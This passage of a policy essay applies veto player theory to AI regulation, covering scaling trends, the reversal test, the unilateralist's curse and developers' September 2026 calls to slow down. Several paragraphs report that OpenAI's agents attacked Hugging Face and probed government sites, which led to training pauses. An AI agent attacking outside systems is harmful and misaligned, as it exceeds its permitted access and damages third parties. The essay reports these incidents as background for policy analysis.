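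In both episodes, the people who wanted less regulation needed a new law, which they failed to get in Washington but got in Brussels. This supports the legal reading of the status quo, because an analyst who assumed that deadlock always protects AI companies would have misjudged who benefited from a veto. Two cases are too few to show how often the default favours regulation, and neither default would have limited the size of the models anyone could train.

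### When the same law permits different things

A critic can accept the premises of the legal reading and still find it misleading, because the same law permits very different activity as models change. A statute that doesn't limit how much AI systems do without human oversight might at first permit a program that drafts emails and, some years later, one that runs a company's computers overnight. This is policy drift, as in the earlier three-player example, where the outcome kept rising while the law stayed the same.

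Legislators know when they vote that the effects of an unchanged law can change as AI develops. Fiefia objected to the proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and by the end a state might face risks that nobody foresaw when the freeze began. A senator who blocks a bill is likewise choosing whatever the existing law will permit in later years. The term "default outcome" suits the critic better than "status quo" because an outcome includes what companies do under the law.

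Defenders of the legal reading can reply that a veto deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the bill had passed. If Utah had adopted HB 286, the largest developers would have published safety plans and reported incidents to the state within 15 days, but they would probably have trained much the same models. The bill's failure left Utah without those duties, but it should not be credited with the growth of AI since then. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor. House members can't have voted down a limit on scaling if none ever came to a vote.

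The reply is sound for proposed bills that a veto player blocked, but it is less convincing where no bill exists. Sponsors who expect a veto may hold a bill back or weaken it, so a veto player can affect the law without casting a vote. General law also complicates the reply, because negligence rules already cover much of the harm that AI systems might cause. A veto on a liability reform could therefore affect how carefully companies develop larger models, even if the bill contained nothing about training.

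To attribute continued scaling to veto players, an analyst would need evidence that a limit on scaling would otherwise have passed. One example would be a sponsor removing a cap on training compute from a draft bill because a particular chamber or the president would have rejected it. The analyst would also have to show that the cap would have stayed in force and that developers would not have trained the same models in another country.

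## The path of rapid scaling as the status quo

When a veto player blocks a limit on AI training, the law stays the same and companies keep training larger models. The status quo can be defined as this continued scaling instead of the existing law. Legislators want laws for their effects, so they compare a bill with what they expect to happen if it fails. At present, they should expect developers to keep increasing the compute, capability and deployment of their models. On this argument, a veto preserves that growth, and adding veto players or moving them further apart makes the growth harder to stop.

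The premises come from Ganghof and Tsebelis, but neither was writing about AI, so the conclusion about scaling is an inference.

Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, makes a similar forecast in *Regulating AI Development* without using veto player theory. He assumes that many actors will go on developing capable AI. He argues that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a trained model is a file that anyone holding it can copy in seconds. He also argues that countries tend to abandon agreements that put them at an economic or military disadvantage. Doctors, farmers and software developers gain from better AI, so he expects them to oppose lasting restraint. Because he thinks governments can't prevent AI development, he wants them to shape it and prepare for its misuse.

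Koonin, however, holds that no country can limit by itself what capabilities exist. If he is right, a single veto preserves less than the argument implies. Suppose the largest training run in the world grows fivefold a year, and an American limit would only cut this to fourfold because developers elsewhere carry on. After two years the largest run would be 25 times its original size without the limit and 16 times with it. A senator who blocked the limit would account only for the difference between 16 and 25, since the growth from 1 to 16 would have happened anyway. Scaling therefore fits the word "default" better as it looks more certain, but any one veto then explains less of it.

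Koonin's claim that nobody can detect training is more convincing for smaller models than for the largest. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on rented computers. The largest training runs need far more chips and electricity, which are harder to hide and which governments can restrict.

### Compute, capability and deployment

"Continued scaling" combines three paths that have different units and speeds. Of these, developers control training compute most directly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, but that rate may no longer hold. Even if it does, the range widens quickly as growth compounds. Three years of growth would multiply compute by 64 at the lower rate and by 125 at the higher one.

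A common measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that the length of task models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, or grows roughly sevenfold a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, the organisation that devised the measure, found that the length they complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or roughly seventeenfold growth a year. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimates are therefore weakest for the newest models, which a law on frontier AI would cover.

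Deployment has grown much more slowly, at least by one count. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or about half a percentage point a month (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, August 2026). Because both figures are rounded, the true rise could be between three and five points. A firm also counts once whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole accounts department runs on AI, so use could be growing far faster than the share of firms using it.

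AI development and AI adoption can also proceed separately. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the capability existed inside the company but did not reach the public. If all training stopped tomorrow, the 78 percent of firms that were not yet using AI could still adopt the models already on sale. A senator who blocks a cap on training compute is therefore protecting a different path from one who blocks a licence requirement for selling AI systems, a distinction that the phrase "the status quo is scaling" obscures.

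### A trend that nobody adopted

No legislature has voted for training compute to grow fivefold a year. A critic could therefore argue that scaling is not a status quo in Tsebelis's sense, because his theory concerns policies, and even a deficit that veto players preserve comes from budgets that somebody approved.

The theory doesn't require anyone to have adopted the status quo, though. A veto player only needs something to compare a proposal with. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, that was an old bridge, whose decay no voter had chosen. If a veto player rejects a proposal, the players are left with whatever happens next, whether or not anyone authorised it.

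The Trump administration considered requiring approval before AI is released and declined, so the absence of a requirement is a deliberate policy. According to Koonin, the administration rescinded its predecessor's order on AI in January 2025. Its own order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and forbids officials to read it as authority for mandatory licences or approval before release. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

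That policy, however, only permits developers to train as much as they like, and they would have complied with it equally if compute had doubled in a year or not grown at all. Scaling can therefore serve as a default, contrary to the critic's claim, but the critic is right that no one chose its speed.

### Whether scaling continues by itself

A law stays in force even if no one acts, but scaling continues only if people keep paying for chips and electricity and keep starting new training runs. Some of them decided not to in August and September 2026.

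In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had since paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would go further and pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. AP reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that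 the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

No legislature voted on any of these pauses, and no veto player could have blocked them. They show that the scaling trajectory can change while the law stays the same, which makes it hard to argue that veto players hold scaling in place.

The size of the bend matters too. If compute grows fivefold a year and a pause moves the whole path back by two weeks, compute is about 6 percent lower at every later date than it would otherwise have been. A difference that small would disappear in the uncertainty of the estimates above. A pause of a full year would leave compute at a fifth of its expected level. The pauses also covered particular companies and particular kinds of training, so a competitor could continue. (Leaders of several AI companies called in September for developers to slow down together, which suggests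 that they did not expect one company's restraint to be enough.)

A defender of the scaling reading can accept all this. The default has to be the best forecast of what happens if a bill fails, but that forecast need not be certain. The old bridge might also have lasted longer than the voters expected. On this view, the pauses give legislators a reason to lower their forecast, perhaps only slightly, and still use it as the default.

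Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A data centre that needs approval does not get connected if the approving body does nothing, so for electricity, inaction results in less scaling. The claim that scaling continues unless public bodies act can therefore apply only to inputs that developers can obtain without a public body's consent.

### What investors expect the law to become

Investors pay for data centres years before they know what the law will allow, so the path without a new law depends on whether they think one is coming. Take an invented data centre that costs 10 billion dollars. It will earn 15 billion if developers remain free to train large models and 5 billion if a law limits them. If investors think such a law has a probability *q*, their expected earnings in billions are

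15(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 15 − 10*q*.

Investors build if expected earnings exceed 10 billion, which happens when *q*, the probability of a limit, is below one half. If that probability is 60 percent, they don't build, even though no law has passed. If an influential senator then promises to block every limit and investors believe her, the probability might fall to 10 percent. Expected earnings would then rise to 14 billion, and construction would begin.

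The argument is partly circular because legislators are supposed to compare a bill with the path that follows if it fails, but that path depends on what investors think legislators will do next. A bill that fails by one vote may leave investors expecting another attempt, while a bill that fails by fifty votes may persuade them to build. Scaling could therefore follow a different path after each vote, even though the law in force is the same.

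The expectation of a limit could also speed up scaling for a year or two. A law that exempts existing systems, as the European postponement did, gives companies a reason to finish more of them before it takes effect.

The scaling reading is still useful despite the circularity, because analysts can ask what investors would expect after a particular bill had failed in a particular way. The answer will usually be a range, and current American signals are mixed. The June order bars anyone from reading it as a licensing power, which should lower *q*. But a later president can replace an order, and Koonin notes that senior economic advisers have argued for releasing frontier models only after someone has shown them to be safe. If anything, the example makes veto players more important to scaling than a count of blocked bills would suggest, because the senator changed the path with a promise before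 anyone had written a bill.

### A case in which a veto prevents development

One published application of the theory to AI takes a lack of development as its status quo. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) studies how AI researchers and engineers have influenced their employers and governments. A short appendix treats research on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision, as a game with three veto players: the employees of AI organisations, their managers, and the American government. The status quo is that the AI community generally does not work on such weapons. The government and some managers want to change this, but a significant group of employees refuses, so the work mostly does not happen.

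Belfield then goes through Tsebelis's three factors. There are few players, but managers and the government seem to have thought there were only two until the employees objected. The players' positions are far apart. He considers the employees fairly cohesive, though they disagree about how far, if at all, to work with the military.

His main example is Google's part in Project Maven, a Department of Defense programme. It became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees' position was stronger because the contract was due to end, so they only had to stop a renewal, much as opponents of the American tax cuts only had to stop an extension. They changed the status quo if the term means what Google was already doing, but preserved it if the term means what would happen without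 a new decision, since the project would lapse unless Google signed again.

The employees had no formal vote, but they could block the work because Google needed them and could not easily replace them. Belfield cites reports that AI specialists with little experience earned between 300,000 and 500,000 dollars a year, and a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. This kind of veto weakens as more people acquire the skills, which Belfield thought likely. The case also fits the theory imperfectly, because he defines a collective veto player as one that agrees by majority rule, but nobody polled Google's staff, and the 3,000 who signed may have been a minority. His description of the weapons debate dates from early 2020, so it is not an account of what AI companies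 do now.

The case is still useful because it shows that the effect of disagreement depends on whose consent an activity needs. Weapons research needs the active consent of the people who would carry it out, so their disagreement prevents it. Training larger commercial models also needs these people's consent, which enough of them have so far given by coming to work, but it does not need a vote in Congress. If enough researchers refused to take part, they would become veto players over scaling too. Disagreement inside the companies would then slow scaling, even though disagreement in Congress would still leave it free to continue.

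### Why the label carries weight

Politicians usually argue over the meaning of "status quo" to gain an advantage rather than to refine a model. People who want a change usually have to justify it, while people who want things to stay as they are often don't have to justify their position. Getting a preferred outcome accepted as the status quo therefore makes it easier to defend.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised this habit in constitutional law. In *The Partial Constitution* he calls it "status quo neutrality" when what people now own and are entitled to is taken as the baseline, so that respecting it looks neutral and departing from it looks partisan. He objects that existing entitlements are products of law, so a government that leaves them alone has made a choice and owes a reason for it, just as it would for a new regulation. Sunstein (2002), *State Action is Always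 Present*, similarly argues that whether a constitution should include social and economic rights has to be decided on the merits, and that asking whether the state has "acted" does not settle it.

His best-known example is the period from 1905 to 1937, when the Supreme Court struck down laws on minimum wages and maximum hours. Sunstein argued that the Court had treated the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract, as if it were part of nature, and so saw a minimum wage as interference with a neutral starting point. The legal scholar David Bernstein examined this history in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein conceded that his original article was not a work of legal history but maintained that the Court had used common law baselines to question legislation.

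The same reasoning applies to frontier AI. A developer relies on property law to keep others from taking its chips, on contract law to rent data centres, and on company law to protect its shareholders from most of the liability for damage its products might do. "Leaving AI alone" means enforcing these rules. On Sunstein's view, an official who does so needs a reason other than preserving the status quo.

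There can be good reasons for treating continued development as the starting point. Sunstein himself defends private property because secure ownership encourages planning and investment and gives citizens some independence from the state, and an official could defend the present treatment of AI developers on the same grounds. Koonin also gives arguments for this starting point that people can check and dispute.

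In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a review of Sunstein's book, Bennett argues that the concept of status quo neutrality is much too elastic. Sunstein applies it both to property under the common law and to widely held beliefs about men and women, and he never specifies what counts as a sufficient reason. Bennett adds that if the government had to justify every existing entitlement afresh whenever someone proposed a change, nobody could form the stable expectations that Sunstein wants property to protect. His criticism is relevant to AI policy because showing that scaling rests on law removes one bad argument for leaving it alone but doesn't supply a better baseline.

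### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a test for status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The study offered customers six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent kept their unreliable service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

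The reversal test applies to any quantity that can be raised or lowered. Someone who thinks raising it would be bad is asked whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present value is better than any nearby value. Few values can be, so she owes an explanation. She may have a good one, for example that the change itself might do more harm than the new value does good, or that the possible losses might outweigh the possible gains.

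"Status quo" can mean either the current value of something or what happens without intervention, and the difference matters for AI. Bostrom and Ord's extended version of the test, which they applied to enhancing human intelligence, involves both senses. Suppose a poison in the water supply would make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Taking the therapy keeps intelligence at its current level. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent the rise. Taking the therapy preserves the status quo in the first sense, while declining to add poison preserves it in the second. Anyone who approves of both decisions seems to have a reason to favour the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

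Supporters of a pause in AI training and supporters of continued scaling can each appeal to one of these senses of "status quo". The table lists what has to happen for different things to stay the same.

| What stays the same | What has to happen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest training run | Developers stop making runs larger | Growth in compute ends, though efficiency gains may still raise capability |
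| Capability of the best models | Developers also hold back more efficient methods | Companies lose the gains they had planned for |
| Growth rate of training compute | Developers raise spending, chips and electricity fast enough | Compute, and probably capability, keeps rising |
| Freedom to train without prior approval | Legislators pass no licensing law | Whatever developers decide to change |

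A politician who supports a pause can say she wants to keep AI as people know it, and her opponent can say he wants the industry to carry on as before. Both descriptions are accurate, but under the reversal test each politician must also explain why a change in either direction would be worse. If he opposes slowing compute growth from fivefold to threefold a year and also opposes subsidies that would raise it to sevenfold, he should explain why fivefold is about right. He might answer that companies spending their own money can judge the right speed well, but those companies would not pay for all the harm a model could do. If she wants to keep capability where it is, she should say whether slightly less capable models would be better still. She might answer that people have experience with today's models and that withdrawing them would be costly.

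Bostrom and Ord's extended test also applies to growth rates. Suppose an electricity shortage threatens to cut compute growth from fivefold to threefold, and the government builds power stations to keep it at fivefold. When the shortage ends, the extra stations would allow sevenfold growth. If an opponent of a pause would keep them running, he wanted faster scaling all along and had no special attachment to the existing rate. The test also works for a supporter of a pause. Suppose she accepts a limit only to offset a sudden breakthrough, but wants to keep it after the breakthrough is exhausted, when growth would fall below the old rate. Then she has a reason to favour slower scaling in any case.

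None of this settles which side a legislator should take. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The range from no growth to fivefold growth every year is very wide.

### A rule of permission

The two readings of the status quo can be reconciled by separating the legal rule that a veto preserves from the scaling that follows. In both the United States and the EU, developers may train models without prior approval, although various laws attach duties to this freedom. When veto players fail to agree on a limit, they preserve this rule. The scaling trajectory is the rule plus what developers do under it. Tsebelis does not make this argument, but it is consistent with his theory, because the rule is a legal status quo and the trajectory is the outcome that players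 expect from it.

The three-player example from the discussion of veto bargaining can show the difference. There, technology *s* advanced by 1 each period whatever anyone did. Suppose instead that developers choose the advance *g* and the law allows any advance up to *G*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + *g*, with 0 ≤ *g* ≤ *G*

Let developers choose an advance of 1 while the law allows 3. A bill that lowered the limit to 2 would change nothing for now, and a player who blocked it would preserve a permission that nobody is using. A bill that lowered the limit to 0.5 would halve the advance, and a player who blocked that one would preserve half of the growth in each later period, provided that developers did not change their minds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses lowered *g* for those companies and left *G* alone. (For training compute, current law sets no such limit, so *G* is whatever chips, electricity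 and money allow.)

The proposal also explains why vetoes can have opposite effects. Under a rule of permission, an activity goes ahead unless the players agree to stop it, whereas a rule of approval blocks it until they agree to allow it. New medicines need approval, as do grid connections for data centres in Texas. Belfield's weapons research resembles these cases, since employees, managers and the government all have to consent. An analyst can usually predict whether divided authority will lead to more or less of an activity, but only by knowing which rule applies.

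*g* and *G* are separate in the equation, but the data centre example showed that investors spend more when they expect the permission to last. What developers do therefore depends partly on the veto players' reputation, and there is no agreed way to measure how much. The permission is also made up of several rules. Liability law, copyright, export controls and electricity permits all affect how fast companies can scale, and different people hold a veto over each. If a country withdrew its permission, training might move abroad, in which case *G* would fall at home while *s* kept rising worldwide.

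Two legislators could also agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One might think that anyone who wants to restrict a lawful business must first show that it is dangerous, while the other might think that a company about to build something more capable than anyone has tested must first show that it is safe. Neither could settle the disagreement by pointing to the status quo.

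## Whom dispersed authority favours

Many people who want stricter AI law believe that divided government helps AI companies. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is about slowness rather than disagreement, but veto player theory seems to explain why governments are slow. Set out in full, the argument is:

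1. Changing the rules on frontier AI takes the agreement of many actors.
2. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, the set of policies that could replace the default.
3. Without an agreement, the default outcome follows.
4. The default outcome suits AI developers.

It concludes that dispersed authority, meaning decision power spread over many actors, favours AI developers.

Changing a federal statute or an EU regulation requires many actors to agree, although a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone. The claim about the winset is true by logic, and the claim that the default follows is true by definition. But none of these three premises is about developers. They show only that an extra veto player helps whoever prefers the default to the policy the others would have adopted.

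The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise. In early July 2026, EU duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start by default in August. If we replace "AI developers" with "job applicants" in the argument, the first three premises stay the same, and the conclusion becomes that dispersed authority favours job applicants.

Developers gain from dispersed authority only if they would do worse under concentrated authority, which depends on who would hold it. In the earlier example, with the law at 1 and veto players at 0.5, 2, 4 and 7, the law cannot change. If one player could decide alone, the player at 7 would tighten the law to 7, while the player at 0.5 would loosen it to 0.5. President Trump has opposed new limits on AI and has tried to weaken state laws, so giving him sole control of American AI law would probably have loosened it.

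### A strict default

Suppose the law in the same example stands at 9, close to a halt in AI development, instead of at 1. The veto players are still at 2, 4 and 7. The players at 2 and 4 prefer every policy below 9 to the current law. The player at 7 prefers only policies between 5 and 9, because 5 and 9 are equally far from 7. The winset therefore runs from 5 to 9.

With the law at 9, adding the permissive player at 0.5 changes nothing, because that player also prefers every less strict policy. When the law was at 1, the same player blocked every change. The table includes two more defaults and, in the last column, a very strict player at 9.5.

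| Default | Winset with players at 2, 4 and 7 | With a fourth player at 0.5 | With a fourth player at 9.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | empty | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | empty | empty | empty |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | empty |

The player at 0.5 affects the winset only when the default is below 2. When the default is between 2 and 7, the other players already disagree about every change, and when it is above 7, the player at 0.5 accepts any change that they accept. So under a strict law, an AI company with an ally at 0.5 gains nothing from that ally's veto. The ally would have to persuade the player at 7 to loosen the law, and even if the ally controlled the agenda, it could bring the law down only to about 5.

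The player at 9.5 is in the opposite position. This player can use its veto to keep development close to a halt when the default is 9, even though the other three would all accept a much looser law, but the veto is no use to it when the default is 1. People who want strict rules on AI therefore have reason to dislike additional veto players until such rules are in force, and to welcome them afterwards.

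### Who gains from blocking

The scale leaves out what developers do under the law, which matters if the status quo is the path of scaling. The next table combines the two readings for the case where the veto players cannot agree on any new act, whether it would restrict developers or help them.

| Default | What happens without agreement | Who gains from blocking | Who needs an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
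| Light law, fast scaling | Developers train and sell larger models | Developers who want to keep expanding, chip makers, customers waiting for better models | People who want limits |
| Light law, stalled scaling | Developers are free to train larger models but lack the money, electricity or methods | People who want less AI, if the blocked act would have helped developers | Developers who want subsidies or faster permits |
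| Binding law in force | Developers' duties continue | People whom the duties protect, companies that have already paid to comply | Developers who want lighter duties |
| Approval required before release | New models stay off the market | People who fear the new models, sellers of models already approved | Developers with a new model to sell |

The common argument describes only the first row. Karpf (2026) has that case in mind in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when he calls the current status quo a race among a few unencumbered companies for market share and investors' money. If scaling stalled, the same companies could lose from deadlock without any change in the law. They would gain little from blocking a limit on training that they couldn't reach anyway, and a blocked subsidy for power stations would hurt them.

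More than one default can apply in the same country. American law sets no cap on training compute, but California already imposes reporting duties on the largest developers. If Congress cannot agree, both the absence of a cap and the reporting duties remain, so whom dispersed authority favours depends on which of them a bill would change.

Approval rules need careful wording because the wording determines what happens when officials can't decide. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the inspections that aircraft pass before they fly. An undecided agency would let a model go on sale if it only had the power to block, but would keep the model off the market if, like an aircraft, it had to pass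 inspection first.

Investors may also value deadlock because it keeps rules stable. Tsebelis cites Witold Henisz, who found that growth and investment are higher where the political system cannot change the economic rules. A developer planning a data centre might accept somewhat stricter rules if it could rely on them for ten years. Developers would then have a reason to favour veto players even if the status quo were not light regulation. But a developer would be unlikely to welcome a ban on its product that nobody could repeal.

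### Joint and separate authority

Dispersed authority is joint when several actors must all agree before something happens, and separate when each can make it happen alone. Suppose three public bodies each have an independent 50 percent chance of favouring a restriction on AI. The chance of a restriction is 12.5 percent if all three must agree, and 87.5 percent if any one of them can impose it. More such bodies would lower the first figure and raise the second.

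Veto player theory is about actors who must all agree before policy can change, but American states can legislate separately. California did not need Utah's consent to pass SB 53. If each of the 50 states had a 2 percent chance of adopting a particular rule in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be about 64 percent. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because states copy each other and face the same lobbying. A company that sells one product nationwide may have to design it for the strictest state or leave that state's market.

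The industry complains that a patchwork of state laws can impose contradictory rules. A company can comply with rules that differ only in strictness by following the strictest, but it can't comply with rules that contradict each other. Keith reports that Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This estimate is less convincing than the complaint about contradictory rules. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

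Federal preemption would turn separate authority into joint authority. If Congress barred the states from adding duties for AI developers, any further duty would need a federal statute. Developers who want preemption are asking for future restrictions to be subject to more joint veto power. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

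Each state also has its own veto players. Utah's Senate stopped HB 286. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. A state usually has fewer partisan veto players when one party controls the governorship and both chambers, so those six can now tighten or loosen AI law more easily than before.

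### The unilateralist's curse

Developers also have separate authority, because the law lets each train and release models without approval. One company can release a new kind of AI system even if every other company has decided against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such separate authority leads to too many harmful initiatives even when everyone means well. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

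Suppose that *N* developers could each release a certain model, whose true value to society is *V*. Each developer's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and a developer releases the model if its estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one developer releases a harmful model is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, a single developer releases the model 16 percent of the time. The chance of a release rises to about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten. This happens even though no developer is greedy or biased, because the release depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

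The same calculation applies, with the sign reversed, when any one actor can stop an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that every signatory must ratify and resolutions that any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto. If four well-meaning veto players judge an AI law whose true value is +1, with errors of the same size, there is again a 50 percent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it.

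Together, these two results give the most defensible version of the common argument. Suppose a harmful release has a value of −1, and a bill worth +1 would prevent it. The release happens if at least one developer overestimates the model's value and at least one veto player underestimates the bill's. With four developers, four veto players and independent errors, the chance of release is 25 percent. With one developer and one veto player, it is 2.5 percent. Dispersed authority thus favours development when any developer can proceed alone but all the veto players must agree to a limit.

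The result changes if the same four officials must all approve each release. A harmful model then reaches the market only if all four misjudge it, which has a probability below 0.1 percent. The officials would also wrongly stop about half of the models with a value of +1. Dispersed authority would work against developers, including those with beneficial models.

It is debatable how well the curse describes frontier AI. Developers read much of the same research, so their errors are probably correlated, and each additional developer then adds less risk than the formula implies. Few companies can afford the largest training runs. The formula also assumes that an initiative's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it, and Anthropic was founded on the opposite belief. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the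 people who build it. If he is right, a careful developer's release of a model may be beneficial even if a careless developer's release of a similar one would be harmful. The formula fits best when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer then can't control how it is used.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation follow a principle of conformity, becoming less willing to act or block on their own judgement alone. They can pool their information, defer to a vote, or demand a larger margin before proceeding. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced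 guidelines.

Critics reply that people acting against prevailing opinion have achieved a great deal. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history may not support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. They answer that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have offset that bias. Neither side has systematically counted cases. The disagreement matters for AI mainly because a harmful release may be impossible to undo.

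### When developers ask for limits

In September 2026 several leading developers called for a slower pace, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the default suits them. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, though he did not propose halting training. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

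Each of the three steps in his plan needs the agreement of more actors than the last. Anthropic could give independent evaluators employee-like access without anyone else's agreement, and it promised to do so. Common limits on the pace of progress need the agreement of the other frontier developers in democratic countries and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. A global arrangement would also need China's agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

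Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Two days later the president rejected it, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), it is unclear which rules he meant. Vice President Vance said the companies' request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

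Some developers had asked for a stricter law than the one in force, and a veto player near the permissive end of the 0-to-10 scale refused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. They had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development until a regulator set safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. The immediate result was the same for Sanders's proposal as for Amodei's, because the president opposed both and their supporters had far fewer votes than they needed to override a veto.

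David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that AI companies needed no law. If their models frightened them, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. He is right that a company can slow its own training runs, and several developers had already paused some of theirs, but a company cannot slow its rivals. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a developer that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. A law that slowed both would give each 3, so a veto on it would leave each 2 worse off, even though each had chosen to race.

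The two could sign an agreement instead, but existing law may prevent it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a court could treat such a deal as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids. Another statute protects joint research, but only partly, so the law firm sees a need for government involvement and perhaps new legislation. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, therefore helps scaling continue, and companies that want to slow down together need a legal change.

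Critics attribute companies' requests for limits to self-interest. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that companies generally want rules that suit them, and that Anthropic would gain an advantage if the state forced its competitors to accept constraints it had already adopted. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For instance, a leading company gains from a rule that costs it $1 million but brings it customers worth $2 million from weaker rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with such regulation, and notes that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for a billion dollars over five years.

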